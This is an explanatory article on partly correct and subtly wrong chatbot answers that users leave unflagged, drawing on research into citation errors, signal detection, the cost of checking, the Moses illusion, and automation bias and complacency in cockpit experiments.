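# Partly correct and subtly wrong AI answers that users do not flag

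## What counts as an unflagged error

An unflagged error is a mistake in an AI system's answer that the user does not openly object to. The user may have missed the mistake, or may have noticed it and said nothing. The term covers large mistakes, but the harder cases are small ones in answers that are otherwise true. Chatbots built on large language models (programs that generate text from patterns learned from a very large body of writing) are prone to these small mistakes because a single reply usually contains many claims.

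Suppose someone with a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol (acetaminophen) an adult can take. The reply contains five claims: paracetamol eases headaches; the usual adult dose is one or two 500-milligram tablets; doses should be at least three hours apart; the limit is eight tablets in 24 hours; and it can be taken with or without food. Four of these match standard British advice, but the third is wrong because doses should be at least four hours apart. The reply also omits a necessary warning that many cold and flu remedies contain paracetamol, which counts towards the limit.

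An answer like this is subtly wrong because three hours looks as reasonable as four, so a user reading it normally would not notice the error. It is also partially correct because it mixes true claims with false ones. An answer whose claims are all true is also partially correct if it leaves out something the user needed.

### Kinds of error

The three-hour gap is a wrong detail. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) collected many like it for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering*. They had two scientists ask a chatbot 68 questions about their own published papers and write down what was wrong with the replies. One reply gave the largest difference between two sets of test results as 16%, but the range in the paper ended at 14%. The researchers sorted the errors into 20 patterns. The chatbot ran on Mixtral, a small open model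 that is now well out of date, so the study is a guide to the kinds of error but not to how often current systems make them.

A mistake can also be in a step of reasoning. In "The daily limit is four grams and a tablet holds half a gram, so ten tablets are safe," both premises are true but the division is wrong, because four grams is eight tablets. A reader who checks only the premises will find no error.

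An answer can also cite a real source that does not support its claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this error from citing a source that does not exist. Readers can often catch an invented source by clicking the link, but they have to read a real one to see whether it supports the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) includes an example from an AI research assistant, which wrote that the accounting firm PwC would invest $1 billion in AI over three years, roughly 0.5% of annual fee income, and cited a PwC press release. The release supports the $1 billion figure but does not mention the percentage, which came from other documents that the assistant had used but not cited. The percentage may well be right, but a reader who opens the link and checks only the $1 billion figure will probably believe the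 whole sentence. This pattern is common. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading commercial models in *Cited but Not Verified*. At least 94% of each model's links worked, but an AI grader found support for the claim in only 39 to 77% of cases.

When facts change, an answer may also be only partly updated. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old medical recommendation and evidence from the guideline that revised it. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions but fully incorporated 77.9%. In a smaller model, the researchers found faults such as a dropped qualifier, the wrong strength of recommendation and the wrong group of patients. Advice with such a fault can look current because it includes the new guidance.

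Omissions are even harder to object to, because every sentence in the answer may be true. In the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, the chatbot was asked how engineers had tested a microphone before deployment. It correctly listed four measurements but left out the calibration settings and test conditions, and the scientists considered the list misleading without them. Omissions can also be the main fault of an otherwise accurate system. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), which compared AI and expert readings of research on microbes and cancer, counted 67 omissions and no hallucinations or distortions in GPT-5's long answers. In a Yale study, AI-drafted clinical notes often lacked details such as how long a symptom had lasted, according to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

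Finally, a reply may be accurate but not answer the question. One of the scientists who worked with Martin-Boyle's team asked how manufacturers make diffractive optics, components that steer light by diffraction, and got an account of their properties and uses. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said. "But it's not the question that was asked." When a question can be read in several ways, deciding whether a reply answers it takes judgement, and the researchers accepted one reply as a fair alternative reading.

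### From an error to a flag

A flag is any overt sign from the user that the answer is wrong: a correction, a complaint, a challenge, a negative rating. To produce one, the user normally has to read the passage, suspect it, check it, recognise the error and say so. The chance of a flag is then a product, in which each probability assumes that the user has completed the step before:

P(flag) = P(read) × P(suspect | read) × P(check | suspect) × P(recognise | check) × P(say so | recognise)

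If a user completed each of the five steps 80% of the time (an invented figure), they would flag 0.8⁵ of the errors, or about 33%, and leave about two-thirds unflagged. The sequence is a simplification because people skip steps. For example, a pharmacist knows that three hours is wrong without checking.

The person with the headache may fail at any point. They may read as far as "one or two tablets" and stop. If they reach the three-hour gap, it doesn't look odd. How readily someone grows suspicious depends on how well they can tell right answers from wrong ones and on how much doubt they need before acting, which signal detection theory measures separately. Checking takes effort even with the packet in the next room, and Axios points out that double-checking can use up the time the tool was supposed to save. A check can also fail. The user might consult a second chatbot that repeats the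 error, or find a page that recommends "four to six hours" and decide that three is close enough.

Even experts leave some errors unflagged. After drawing up their list of error patterns, Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked ten more scientists to read a chatbot's answers to questions about their own papers and comment aloud. All ten found incorrect claims, but only one pointed out fabricated citation details unprompted, after happening to notice mistakes in their own name. When a checklist then asked about citations specifically, eight identified such errors. The checklist always came after the free reading, so a second look may explain part of the gain. Still, most of the scientists did not think to examine the references until they were prompted.

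An omission gives the user almost nothing to notice. The paracetamol answer doesn't mention flu remedies, so the user can suspect a gap only if they already have some idea of what belongs there. One of the ten scientists worried that a reader new to a paper couldn't tell that the chatbot had ignored an important section.

The last step, saying so, differs from the others because a user can fail at it without being deceived. Someone who sees "four hours" on the packet and follows it has solved their problem, and may see no reason to tell the chatbot. In a log of the conversation, this person looks the same as someone who believed the answer, so a user's silence is only weak evidence of what they believed. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) defines an invisible failure as one where something went wrong and the user gave no overt indication of it. One of its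 categories, the walkaway, is a conversation that the user ends abruptly and without explanation.

### Overreliance, automation bias and complacency

Overreliance means accepting or acting on AI output that is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that it is a behaviour, unlike trust, which is an attitude. People can distrust a chatbot and follow it anyway because they are short of time. An unflagged error therefore need not involve overreliance, because the person who quietly followed the packet didn't rely on the error but didn't flag it either.

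Partially correct answers make overreliance hard to measure. Earlier experiments typically gave people one recommendation and recorded whether they accepted or rejected it. But someone reading the paracetamol answer might adopt the dose, ignore the timing and never think about the flu remedy, which a single score cannot capture. Even simple agreement is ambiguous, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, because a user who already believed in a three-hour gap would have acted the same way without the chatbot.

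Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Automation complacency is monitoring an automated system too little for how reliable it is, so that its failures go unnoticed. Researchers long treated the two separately, until *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed both literatures and proposed a model of both based on attention. They differ most clearly in what triggers the mistake. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice.

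Automation bias and complacency can both be present when no harm results. Someone who lets a chatbot's correct answer replace their own thinking shows automation bias, but has not overrelied on the chatbot, because the answer was right. A careful user can also overrely on a chatbot with little sign of bias or complacency, for example by checking the three-hour gap against an unreliable website, finding the same figure there and accepting it.

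Research on cockpit automation defines two kinds of mistake that people make with automated aids. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without verifying it or despite contrary information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students worked through simulated flights with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

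The aid failed to announce six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it, who watched for themselves, missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong directive, which the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. Students with the aid still did better over all 100 events, with 88.67 correct responses to 83.68, but relying on it led to a cluster of mistakes where it failed.

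The same pair of errors occurs outside aviation. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no such software. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies the terms to clinicians who use AI. In that setting, a psychologist makes an omission error by failing to act because the AI did not prompt them.

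With a chatbot, taking the next dose after three hours is a commission error. Taking a flu remedy on top of the tablets, because the answer contained no warning against it, is an omission error. (An omission in the answer often leads to an omission error, which is a lapse by the reader rather than a defect in the text.) In the cockpit task, Skitka's students had accurate instruments in front of them the whole time, whereas a chatbot user usually has to find the equivalent and may not know where to look. The user is therefore less clearly negligent, but the error is at least as likely to go unnoticed.

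### The arithmetic of long answers

The more claims an answer makes, the more likely it is to contain an error. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, an answer with five claims has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of being entirely right, and an answer with 20 claims has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). Nearly two in three of the 20-claim answers would contain at least one error, even though 19 of their 20 claims are true on average.

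Spot checks do little to reveal this. A user who looks up three of the 20 claims will find all three correct about 86% of the time. If errors are independent, that result provides no information about the other 17 claims, which have only a 42% chance of all being correct. The user will still tend to feel reassured, and has some reason to, since almost every claim they could have checked was true. Higher accuracy helps, but even at 99% per claim, 18% of 20-claim answers contain an error.

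The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is a simplification because one mistake often causes the next. A chatbot in the study by Martin-Boyle and colleagues expanded "BVI noise", a term from the study of rotor noise, as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction", and then built a matching explanation around the wrong kind of sound source. When errors cluster like this, more answers are entirely correct than the calculation suggests, but the incorrect ones contain more errors. If the 20 claims in each answer were either all true or all false, 95% of answers would be entirely correct and 5% would be entirely false. If every answer had exactly one false claim, none would be entirely correct. The average accuracy per claim is 95% in both cases, so that figure alone does not determine how many answers contain an error. Clustering does not necessarily make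 errors easier to spot. The explanation of BVI noise was internally consistent, and the researchers thought it might well convince a non-expert.

Claims also differ in difficulty. An AI is very unlikely to be wrong in saying that paracetamol eases headaches. It is more likely to get the exact interval between doses wrong, and the user will act on that interval. The calculation also leaves out omissions, because a missing warning is not a claim. All 20 statements could be true and the answer could still fail to mention the flu remedy.

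## Theories of why a plausible error gets past a reader

Three theories, all rooted in research older than chatbots, explain how a reader can let a plausible error through. According to signal detection theory, people who rarely encounter errors need stronger evidence before they reject anything. According to cost-benefit theories, readers accept an answer because they decide, often sensibly, that checking it isn't worth the effort. Research on shallow reading suggests that people compare a sentence only loosely with what they know, so they overlook a wrong word that resembles the right one. More than one theory may explain the same missed error, since a reader can be unsuspicious, busy and inattentive at once.

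### Signal detection

Imagine a reader who accepts or rejects each of many answers. The share of wrong answers that they reject is the hit rate, H, and the share of right answers that they reject is the false-alarm rate, F. Signal detection theory turns these into two other numbers:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, from the centre of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity measures how well the reader tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion measures how suspicious the reader must be before rejecting an answer, so a reader with a higher criterion accepts more answers. The hit rate alone is a misleading measure of sensitivity, because a reader who rejected every answer would catch every error even if they couldn't tell wrong answers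 from right ones.

Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, and that a reader rejects 70% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones (these figures are invented). The reader's d′, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, is about 1.8. Their criterion, which measures how reluctant they are to reject an answer, is 0.38. The chatbot then improves until only 5% of its answers are wrong, and the reader relaxes, rejecting 30% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones. Their d′ is still about 1.8, but their criterion has risen to 1.43.

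Out of 1,000 answers, 200 used to contain errors, and the reader missed 60 of them (30%). Now 50 contain errors, and the reader misses 35 (70%). If the reader had stayed as suspicious as before, they would have missed only 15. Undetected errors have fallen from 6% of answers to 3.5%, but the reader misses a larger share of the errors that remain. A study that reports only one of these rates can make the same change look like progress or decline.

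Relaxing in this way can be reasonable. If accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally bad, a reader should reject an answer only when the evidence is more than (1 − p)/p times as likely if the answer is wrong as if it is right, where p is the share of answers that are wrong. That threshold is 4 when 20% of answers are wrong and 19 when 5% are. A reader may therefore be right to accept a slightly odd figure from the new, more accurate chatbot that they should have rejected from the old one. If accepting a wrong answer is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, both thresholds fall to a tenth of these values, but the second is still almost five times the first.

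Most of the evidence that people behave like this comes from visual search. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for targets in cluttered images, somewhat like those baggage screeners see. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity raised the criterion by 1.80 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, and the researchers lacked usable data for more than half of the comparisons that qualified.

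Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, asked 20 volunteers to look for tools among everyday objects and gave half of them a key that reversed their previous response. Volunteers without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the displays had one and 31% when 2% did. Those with the key missed 4% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often see the rare target but have already pressed "absent" out of habit. If that habit fully explained the effect, rarity would hardly matter to someone reading a chatbot's answer, who isn't pressing a key every few seconds.

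But ten people per group is very few, and later work suggests that habit is only part of the cause. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including forcing people to slow down. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms, as would be expected from a shift in criterion. In *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, Schneier (2010) quotes a study in which targets appeared in 98% of images. False alarms rose, but people did not press "present" any faster.

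Mitroff himself later reported a large effect in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which used millions of trials from a smartphone game about airport security. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players may also have missed the rarest items because they were less familiar with them.

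Judging an answer is more like classifying an object in plain view than finding one in clutter, and rarity can cause misses in classification too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven people raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies a mistake that most people make.

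The main doubt about applying this to chatbots is that users usually get no feedback on their judgments. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift when experimenters told people after each trial whether they had been right. Without feedback, the effect can vanish. In some sorting tasks it reverses, and people stretch a category to include borderline cases as it grows rarer. Epping's students had no feedback during the main task, but they knew what proportion of the cells was cancerous. Chatbot users usually don't know the error rate either, and must infer it from the mistakes they happen to notice. They are also reading to learn something, whereas every volunteer in these experiments knew there were targets to find. The theory therefore gives good reason to expect people to miss a larger share of errors as chatbots improve, but not to expect a shift as large as in the laboratory.

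The distinction between sensitivity and criterion is useful for any study of AI advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly distinguishes between how often people follow an AI and how well they tell its good advice from its bad. A warning that halves the number of wrong answers people accept may not make them better judges, because they may also reject more of the right ones.

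### The cost of checking

Signal detection theory describes a judgement made on the evidence at hand, but a reader can often get more evidence by checking. Let p be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error (a probability, unrelated to d′), L the loss that finding it avoids, and c the cost of the check. A reader who accepts the answer unchecked can expect to lose p × L. A reader who checks pays c, and still suffers the loss if the answer is wrong and the check fails, for an expected total of c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

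p × d × L > c

Suppose an error would cost $200, a check finds 80% of errors, and the check takes $5 worth of the reader's time. A check saves $8 on average if 5% of answers are wrong but only $3.20 if 2% are wrong, so checking is worthwhile only when the error rate is just over 3% or higher.

At a 2% error rate, accepting 1,000 answers unchecked would cost $4,000, from 20 errors. Checking them all would cost $5,800, with $5,000 spent on the checks and $800 lost to the four errors they miss. The reader who never checks is better off, and leaves all 20 errors unflagged. Accepting answers unchecked is reasonable in this sense when they are reliable, when little depends on them, or when a check is expensive or unlikely to work. But the calculation covers only the reader's own losses. If an error harms a patient or a client, a check may be well worth making overall but still not benefit the person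 who has to make it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) proposes that people roughly weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. It predicts less overreliance when more is at stake, as with an email to one's boss, and when checking is easier. This could account for earlier experiments in which adding an explanation to an AI's answer did not reduce overreliance, because working through the explanation took about as much effort as solving the problem alone. By this theory, an explanation should help when the task is hard and the explanation makes the answer easier to verify. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, similarly distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative. A citation of a 90-page report, for example, may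 make an answer look more authoritative without making it easier to verify.

Besides taking time, checking draws attention away from other work, which is central to the attention model of complacency. A check that finds an error also leaves the reader with the work of fixing it. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a simulation of how habits of checking spread or die out, includes that work in the cost of verification. If repairing the error in the example took $80 worth of work, finding it would save $120 rather than $200. A check at a 5% error rate would then be worth $4.80, slightly less than it costs.

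The rule is also a poor guide if a reader applies it to whole answers. An average error rate of 2% could come from two sorts of claim: a fifth of the claims, such as exact doses and dates, are wrong 8% of the time, and the rest are wrong 0.5% of the time. Checking every claim would lose money, but checking only the risky fifth would be worth $12.80 per claim and cost $5. A reader who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that checking is pointless.

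In practice the reader has to estimate p, and the estimate is likely to be too low because they can count only the errors they notice. If the true rate is 5% and they notice 30% of the errors, they will see mistakes in 1.5% of answers. At that rate a check seems to be worth $2.40, so they stop checking even though a check is still worth more than it costs. Once they stop, they notice even fewer errors, and their estimate falls further.

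*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged an AI to be less accurate after it failed at an easy task than after it failed at a hard one. A chatbot that answers every easy question correctly may therefore seem more reliable on difficult ones than it is. Conversely, someone who has just seen a ridiculous mistake may underestimate the AI and waste time checking answers that are almost certainly right.

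A more basic objection is that readers may never decide whether to check. Someone who adopts the chatbot's answer without deliberating, which some researchers call cognitive surrender, has not considered whether a check is worth $5. The same is true of someone who sees no reason to doubt the answer. If readers did weigh this, raising the stakes should make them noticeably more careful, but in experiments on shallow reading it barely did.

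### Shallow reading

People asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" usually answer "two", even though most of them know that it was Noah who built the ark in the Bible. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarises the 1981 experiments in which Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated this effect, which psychologists call the Moses illusion. They warned participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but people who had the relevant knowledge still answered as if nothing were wrong 52.3% of the time across four such questions. When participants marked statements true or false instead, the figure fell to 26.5%. Replacing Moses with Nixon removed the illusion.

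The usual explanation is partial matching, in which readers compare the words with what they remember and accept a sentence once enough of it fits. Moses is a close match for Noah because, as Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) point out in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*, both are biblical figures and old men with beards, and both are associated with stories about water. Nixon shares none of these features. Loose matching is normally useful, since people rarely meet a fact in the exact words in which they learned it. *Bilinguals are better than monolinguals in detecting manipulative discourse* describes the same habit as settling for a "good enough" representation of a sentence. Many people find "More people have been to Russia than I have" acceptable until someone asks them what it means.

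Other explanations have less support. Kamas and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people were slower and less accurate at reporting a wrong name than at ignoring it. Reporting should have been easier if people noticed the error but politely answered the question they thought the speaker intended. People also did not simply skip the name, since they spent at least as long reading it when they missed the error as when they caught it. Studying the relevant facts beforehand improved their knowledge but did not help them spot the wrong names.

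Kamas and colleagues then used signal detection to test what helps readers notice the error. When the wrong name was printed in capitals, participants missed it 25% of the time instead of 34%. Part of that gain came from greater suspicion, because they also rejected more sound questions. In another experiment, students who only had to say whether each question contained an error, without answering it, were more willing to call questions faulty but no better at telling which ones were. Sensitivity improved without a reliable shift in bias only when the preceding question asked about something that set the two figures apart, such as which sea Moses parted. Participants then missed 30% of the errors, compared with 41 to 42% after other questions. Reminding readers of the specific fact that a mistake contradicts may therefore help them more than telling them to watch for mistakes.

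Speckmann and Unkelbach tested whether people miss a wrong name in a question because they don't try hard enough. In four experiments with 914 participants, every question came with a list of possible responses, including that it could not be answered. People still missed the wrong names. In the second experiment, they did so 52% of the time even on questions where they later supplied the right name. The last two experiments offered some students up to €12 for correct answers, with deductions for wrong ones. Across both, students who could earn the most fell for an average of 7.78 of 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.92 for students with no such incentive. The paid students chose "don't know" more often but did not give more correct answers overall. Twelve euros is a small sum compared with the harm from a wrong dose, but the result counts against the idea that readers miss such errors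 mainly because they have too little to lose.

A related theory is that people treat fluency, the ease with which they take something in, as a sign that it is true. Chatbots write smoothly whether or not they are right, so a reader who relied on this cue would trust their errors as much as their facts. In the two experiments in *Fluency and the detection of misleading questions*, Song and Schwarz (2008) printed the Moses question and others in a font that was easy or hard to read. Readers of the hard font noticed more of the wrong names but gave fewer correct answers to questions that contained no error. The researchers suggest that the hard font made people rely less on the first answer that came to mind, which is a hindrance when that answer is right. The experiments measured whether people noticed an error, not how true a statement seemed to them, so they support the theory only indirectly.

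Partial matching predicts that people will miss the errors that most resemble the truth. Language models seem likely to produce such errors, because they choose words that commonly occur in similar contexts. If the correct answer is "four hours", a model is more likely to write "three hours" than "three weeks", and "three hours" is the error a reader will miss.

It is less clear how often the illusion occurs in ordinary use. In the Moses question, people have to work out the number of animals, and the name is incidental. A chatbot user who asks how long to wait between doses is paying attention to the interval itself. The drop in missed errors from 52.3% to 26.5% when people judged statements suggests that they do better when the claim itself is in question, though they still missed about a quarter of the errors. Partial matching may therefore explain missed errors in the background of an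 answer better than missed errors in the part the user asked for.

### Readers who do not know the answer

The Moses experiments concern people who know the right answer. Users often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they have little or nothing to compare its response with.

In signal detection terms, a reader who cannot tell wrong answers from right ones has a d′ of zero, so they reject both at the same rate (H = F). If 5% of 1,000 answers are wrong and this reader rejects 30% of everything, they discard 15 wrong answers and 285 right ones. Of the 700 they keep, 35 are wrong, which is still 5%. Being more suspicious would make them discard more right answers without lowering the error rate among those they keep. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice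 and to act on the difference. A reader without the relevant knowledge cannot make that distinction just by reading carefully.

Checking is also harder for novices. Suppose an answer has a 5% chance of containing an error that would lose the user $200. A check is worth $8 to someone who would find the error 80% of the time, but only $3 to a novice who would find it 30% of the time. The check probably also takes the novice longer, since they have to learn which sources to trust and what to look for. By this arithmetic, the people least able to spot an error also have the least reason to look for one, unless someone makes the check easier or the stakes are high.

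Most readers know something about the subject but not the exact answer. A person with a headache may not know the right interval between doses of paracetamol, but they know that people take painkillers every few hours. That is enough to reject "every three minutes" but not to question "every three hours". They could find the error by checking the interval on the packet, but not by rereading the answer.

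## Experiments on complacency with earlier automation

Psychologists studied how people supervise fallible machines long before chatbots existed, mostly with simulated cockpits and control rooms. In a typical experiment, a machine takes over a job the participant could do alone, such as watching gauges. The experimenters choose when the machine fails, so they know which failures each participant should have caught.

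### Supervising an automated monitor

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Under the full workload, they simultaneously steered by hand, managed fuel, and supervised an automated routine that checked the engine for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

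For some participants, the automated routine detected about 88% of malfunctions throughout, and for others it detected a little over half. For the rest, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants whose routine had constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose routine varied in reliability caught 82%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

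The number of failures can't explain this gap. The changing routine failed more often than the consistently good one and less often than the consistently poor one, so if only the failure rate mattered, detection should have fallen between the two. A more likely explanation is that shifting performance gives people a reason to keep watching the machine.

When the experimenters removed the steering and fuel tasks, people caught nearly all the failures, however reliable the routine was. They could evidently see a failure when they looked, so the misses came from how they divided their attention. This is the main reason researchers came to regard complacency as a problem of doing several things at once.

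Participants in that study encountered failures repeatedly, which operators of real equipment seldom do. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once per session. About half of the participants who had several tasks to handle caught the failure. This rate is imprecise because each person contributed only one yes-or-no result. Some of the misses may also reflect the low-prevalence effect, since the failure was so rare. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) used a similar task and found the poorest detection when the automation was highly reliable throughout.

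### Following a decision aid

An automated monitor fails by staying silent, but an aid that recommends actions can also give bad advice. In Skitka's simulated flights, students with such an aid made both omission and commission errors. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported that students without the aid outperformed those who had it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the result as cause for alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better over the whole task.

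The figures in Skitka's report for NASA show how an aid can improve someone's overall record and still cause most of their remaining mistakes. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, students who had it averaged 83.03 correct responses and those without it averaged 71.85, a difference of about 11. On the 12 events where the aid failed, students who had it scored about 6 lower than those without it. If those rates held, the aid would stop raising the overall score once it failed on about 20% of events instead of 12%. The comparison is rough, because any response to an unannounced event counted as noticing it, and because people might watch a worse aid more closely.

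The users don't seem to have made those mistakes because they overestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they guessed that it had announced 81%. They underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar amount, and all of them remembered that the gauges and other instruments were always right. Even so, 23% of them followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none.

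A better predictor was whether students felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility for watching the gauges and the map. That feeling correlated at 0.66 with following wrong directives and at 0.44 with missing unannounced events. The students answered these questions after the task, so they may have been describing how they behaved more than why. According to slides from the National Academies, the correlation between trusting automation and depending on it is usually positive but often low, so measuring trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

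Skitka's students received a mix of good and bad advice, whereas Wickens and colleagues (2015) examined what happens when advice first fails after a run of successes. Their participants diagnosed problems in a simulated environmental control process. Some had an aid that was right on several trials in a row and then, without warning, gave either no advice or wrong advice. A control group had no aid.

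When the aid was right, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. Wrong advice and missing advice both undid some of that benefit, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. People whose aid gave no advice took longer and became only modestly less accurate. Earlier comparisons were unfair because participants had more reason to expect one kind of failure than the other, and this design removed that difference. The result matches Skitka's experiment, in which students with an aid followed wrong directives more often than they missed events the aid failed to announce.

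The pattern differs for alarms, where false alarms cause more trouble than missed events because people learn to ignore a device that keeps sounding for no reason. People have no such reason to ignore a decision aid that is nearly always right. Wickens and colleagues concluded that an aid should show when it is less certain.

Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, argues that the more of a job a machine takes over, the more it helps when it works and the worse people cope when it fails, partly because they have lost track of what is going on. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) questioned whether this holds in complex workplaces, and presented results from a process-control scenario that they believed contradicted it. Defenders of the claim replied that weaknesses in the simulation and its measures limited that conclusion. The disagreement is about how far the laboratory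 results generalise. The same question applies to most of the experiments described here, because many of the participants were students with an hour or two of practice.

### A shared cause in attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attribute complacency and automation bias to the same process. People have limited attention and give it to whatever seems to need it. A machine that has been right many times seems to need little, so they attend to the tasks that only they can do. How closely they watch the machine depends on the person, the situation and the machine itself. Someone who is inclined to rely on automation, has a heavy workload and uses a machine that has rarely failed is likely to watch it least.

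A person who isn't watching the gauge is likely to miss a fault that the machine doesn't report, and to carry out a wrong action that it recommends. People can also look at the gauge without taking in what it shows, so they may follow bad advice even when they appear to have checked.

The model also includes feedback. Because the machine is usually right, most lapses in monitoring do no harm, and each harmless lapse makes the next more likely. An obvious failure draws people's attention back to the machine, which may be why the alternating routine in the 1993 experiment kept them alert. The feedback would also explain how complacency can develop without anyone deciding to trust a machine more.

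Parasuraman and Manzey concluded from the studies they reviewed that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Their model suggests that practice fails because it mostly gives people more experience of not checking a reliable machine and coming to no harm. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it.

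Skitka's second flight experiment tests these last claims directly. Of its 144 students, a third worked alone and the rest worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. One group was told that they could verify the aid's directives, and another was told that they had to. A third group was told about both kinds of error and how to avoid them, including by watching the instruments when the aid was silent. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every directive.

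Only the lesson about errors reduced the number of wrong directives that students followed. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of six, compared with 3.84 in the group with ordinary instructions, who were told that they could verify, and 3.31 in the group told that they must. None of the measures reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed, which averaged 1.85 of six. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the published version of the study. Training did not prevent automation bias, since trained students still followed 43% of the wrong directives, but they followed about a third fewer than the group with ordinary instructions.

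Working in pairs did not help either. Both people in each pair were busy, as the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on as well as instruments to watch. The experiment therefore did not test how much a second person with nothing else to do would have caught. Skitka also cites a companion simulation in which pairs of professional pilots made the same errors, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

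### The dispute over complacency

Some researchers doubt that complacency explains anything. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) called it a folk model, meaning an everyday label that appears to explain an event but only renames it. An accident investigator might find that a pilot missed a warning, conclude that the pilot was complacent, and then cite the missed warning as evidence. Without a way to measure complacency separately from the mistake, no evidence could show that the explanation is false.

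Moray and Inagaki (2000) objected that missing a failure does not establish complacency, which exists only where someone monitors a machine less often than they should. A person with several things to watch has to look away from each of them at times, so they will miss some events even with the best possible schedule.

In Skitka's task, a gauge that went out of range returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. A student who glanced at it every 20 seconds (an invented figure) would therefore see about half of the problems that the aid failed to announce. If steering required the rest of the student's time, doing the whole job well would mean missing the other half. On this view, the 33% detection rate in the 1993 experiment does not by itself prove that participants were complacent. To prove that, the experimenters would have had to work out how often participants should have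 looked at the engine display.

In reply, Parasuraman and Manzey define a person as complacent if they monitor an automated system less often than some standard requires and performance suffers as a result. Eye trackers can record how often people look at a display whether or not they miss anything on it, so complacency no longer has to be inferred from the mistake it is supposed to explain. This answers the charge of circularity, but it doesn't settle what the standard should be, which is the harder part of Moray and Inagaki's objection.

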